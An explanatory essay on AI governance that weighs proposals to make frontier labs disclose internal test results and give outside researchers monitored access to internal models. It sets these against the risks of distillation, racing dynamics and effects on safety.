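Opponents of training AGI in secret want companies to publish their most important internal test results and let employees describe how they use the latest models. One proposal would also give at least ten thousand outside researchers access to every model a company uses internally. The researchers would look for dangerous behavior and study alignment while the company closely monitored their use.

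Critics argue that releasing research and models would help rivals a great deal. It could show them which research directions work, help them raise money and let them distill the models.

The distillation risk looks manageable if each researcher can generate only a limited amount of text. Epoch AI reports that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distill DeepSeek-R1. If each researcher could generate a million tokens, a follower would need the output of 4,000 researchers, and forty dishonest ones would supply only 1 percent of it. Auditors could also read a random sample of the conversations.

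Preventing disclosure from encouraging rivals is harder. One supporter of openness used to worry that announcing progress toward AGI would make rivals race harder, but now thinks they will race about as hard as they can anyway. He also expects China's government to find out about the progress even if the American public doesn't, noting that the Manhattan Project stayed secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.

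That comparison is less convincing for competition between American companies, which are unlikely to spy on one another as effectively as the Soviet Union spied on the Manhattan Project. A small developer of open models may learn even less without a public announcement. Disclosure could therefore help those developers even if China's government already had the information.

The effect on safety depends partly on what a leader would do with a longer lead. Helping rivals makes everyone less safe if the leader would have spent the time on precautions, but if it would race ahead regardless, secrecy mainly keeps others from noticing the danger. Anthropic's delay is some evidence that a leader will give up time for safety, but the AI Futures Project's estimate suggests it has given up very little so far.

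Compulsory disclosure could also hurt careful companies the most, since a company that spends heavily on protecting its secrets may also spend more on safety. But it could slow the whole field, because companies might invest less in making discoveries they had to reveal. One critic who raised these possibilities wasn't sure how much weight to give them.

Solaiman and colleagues recommended in 2019 that labs tell one another more about unpublished work. If OpenAI had known that students were close to copying GPT-2, for instance, it could have considered that when deciding how long to withhold the model. But a lab that learns a rival is close to a breakthrough may hurry to get there first.
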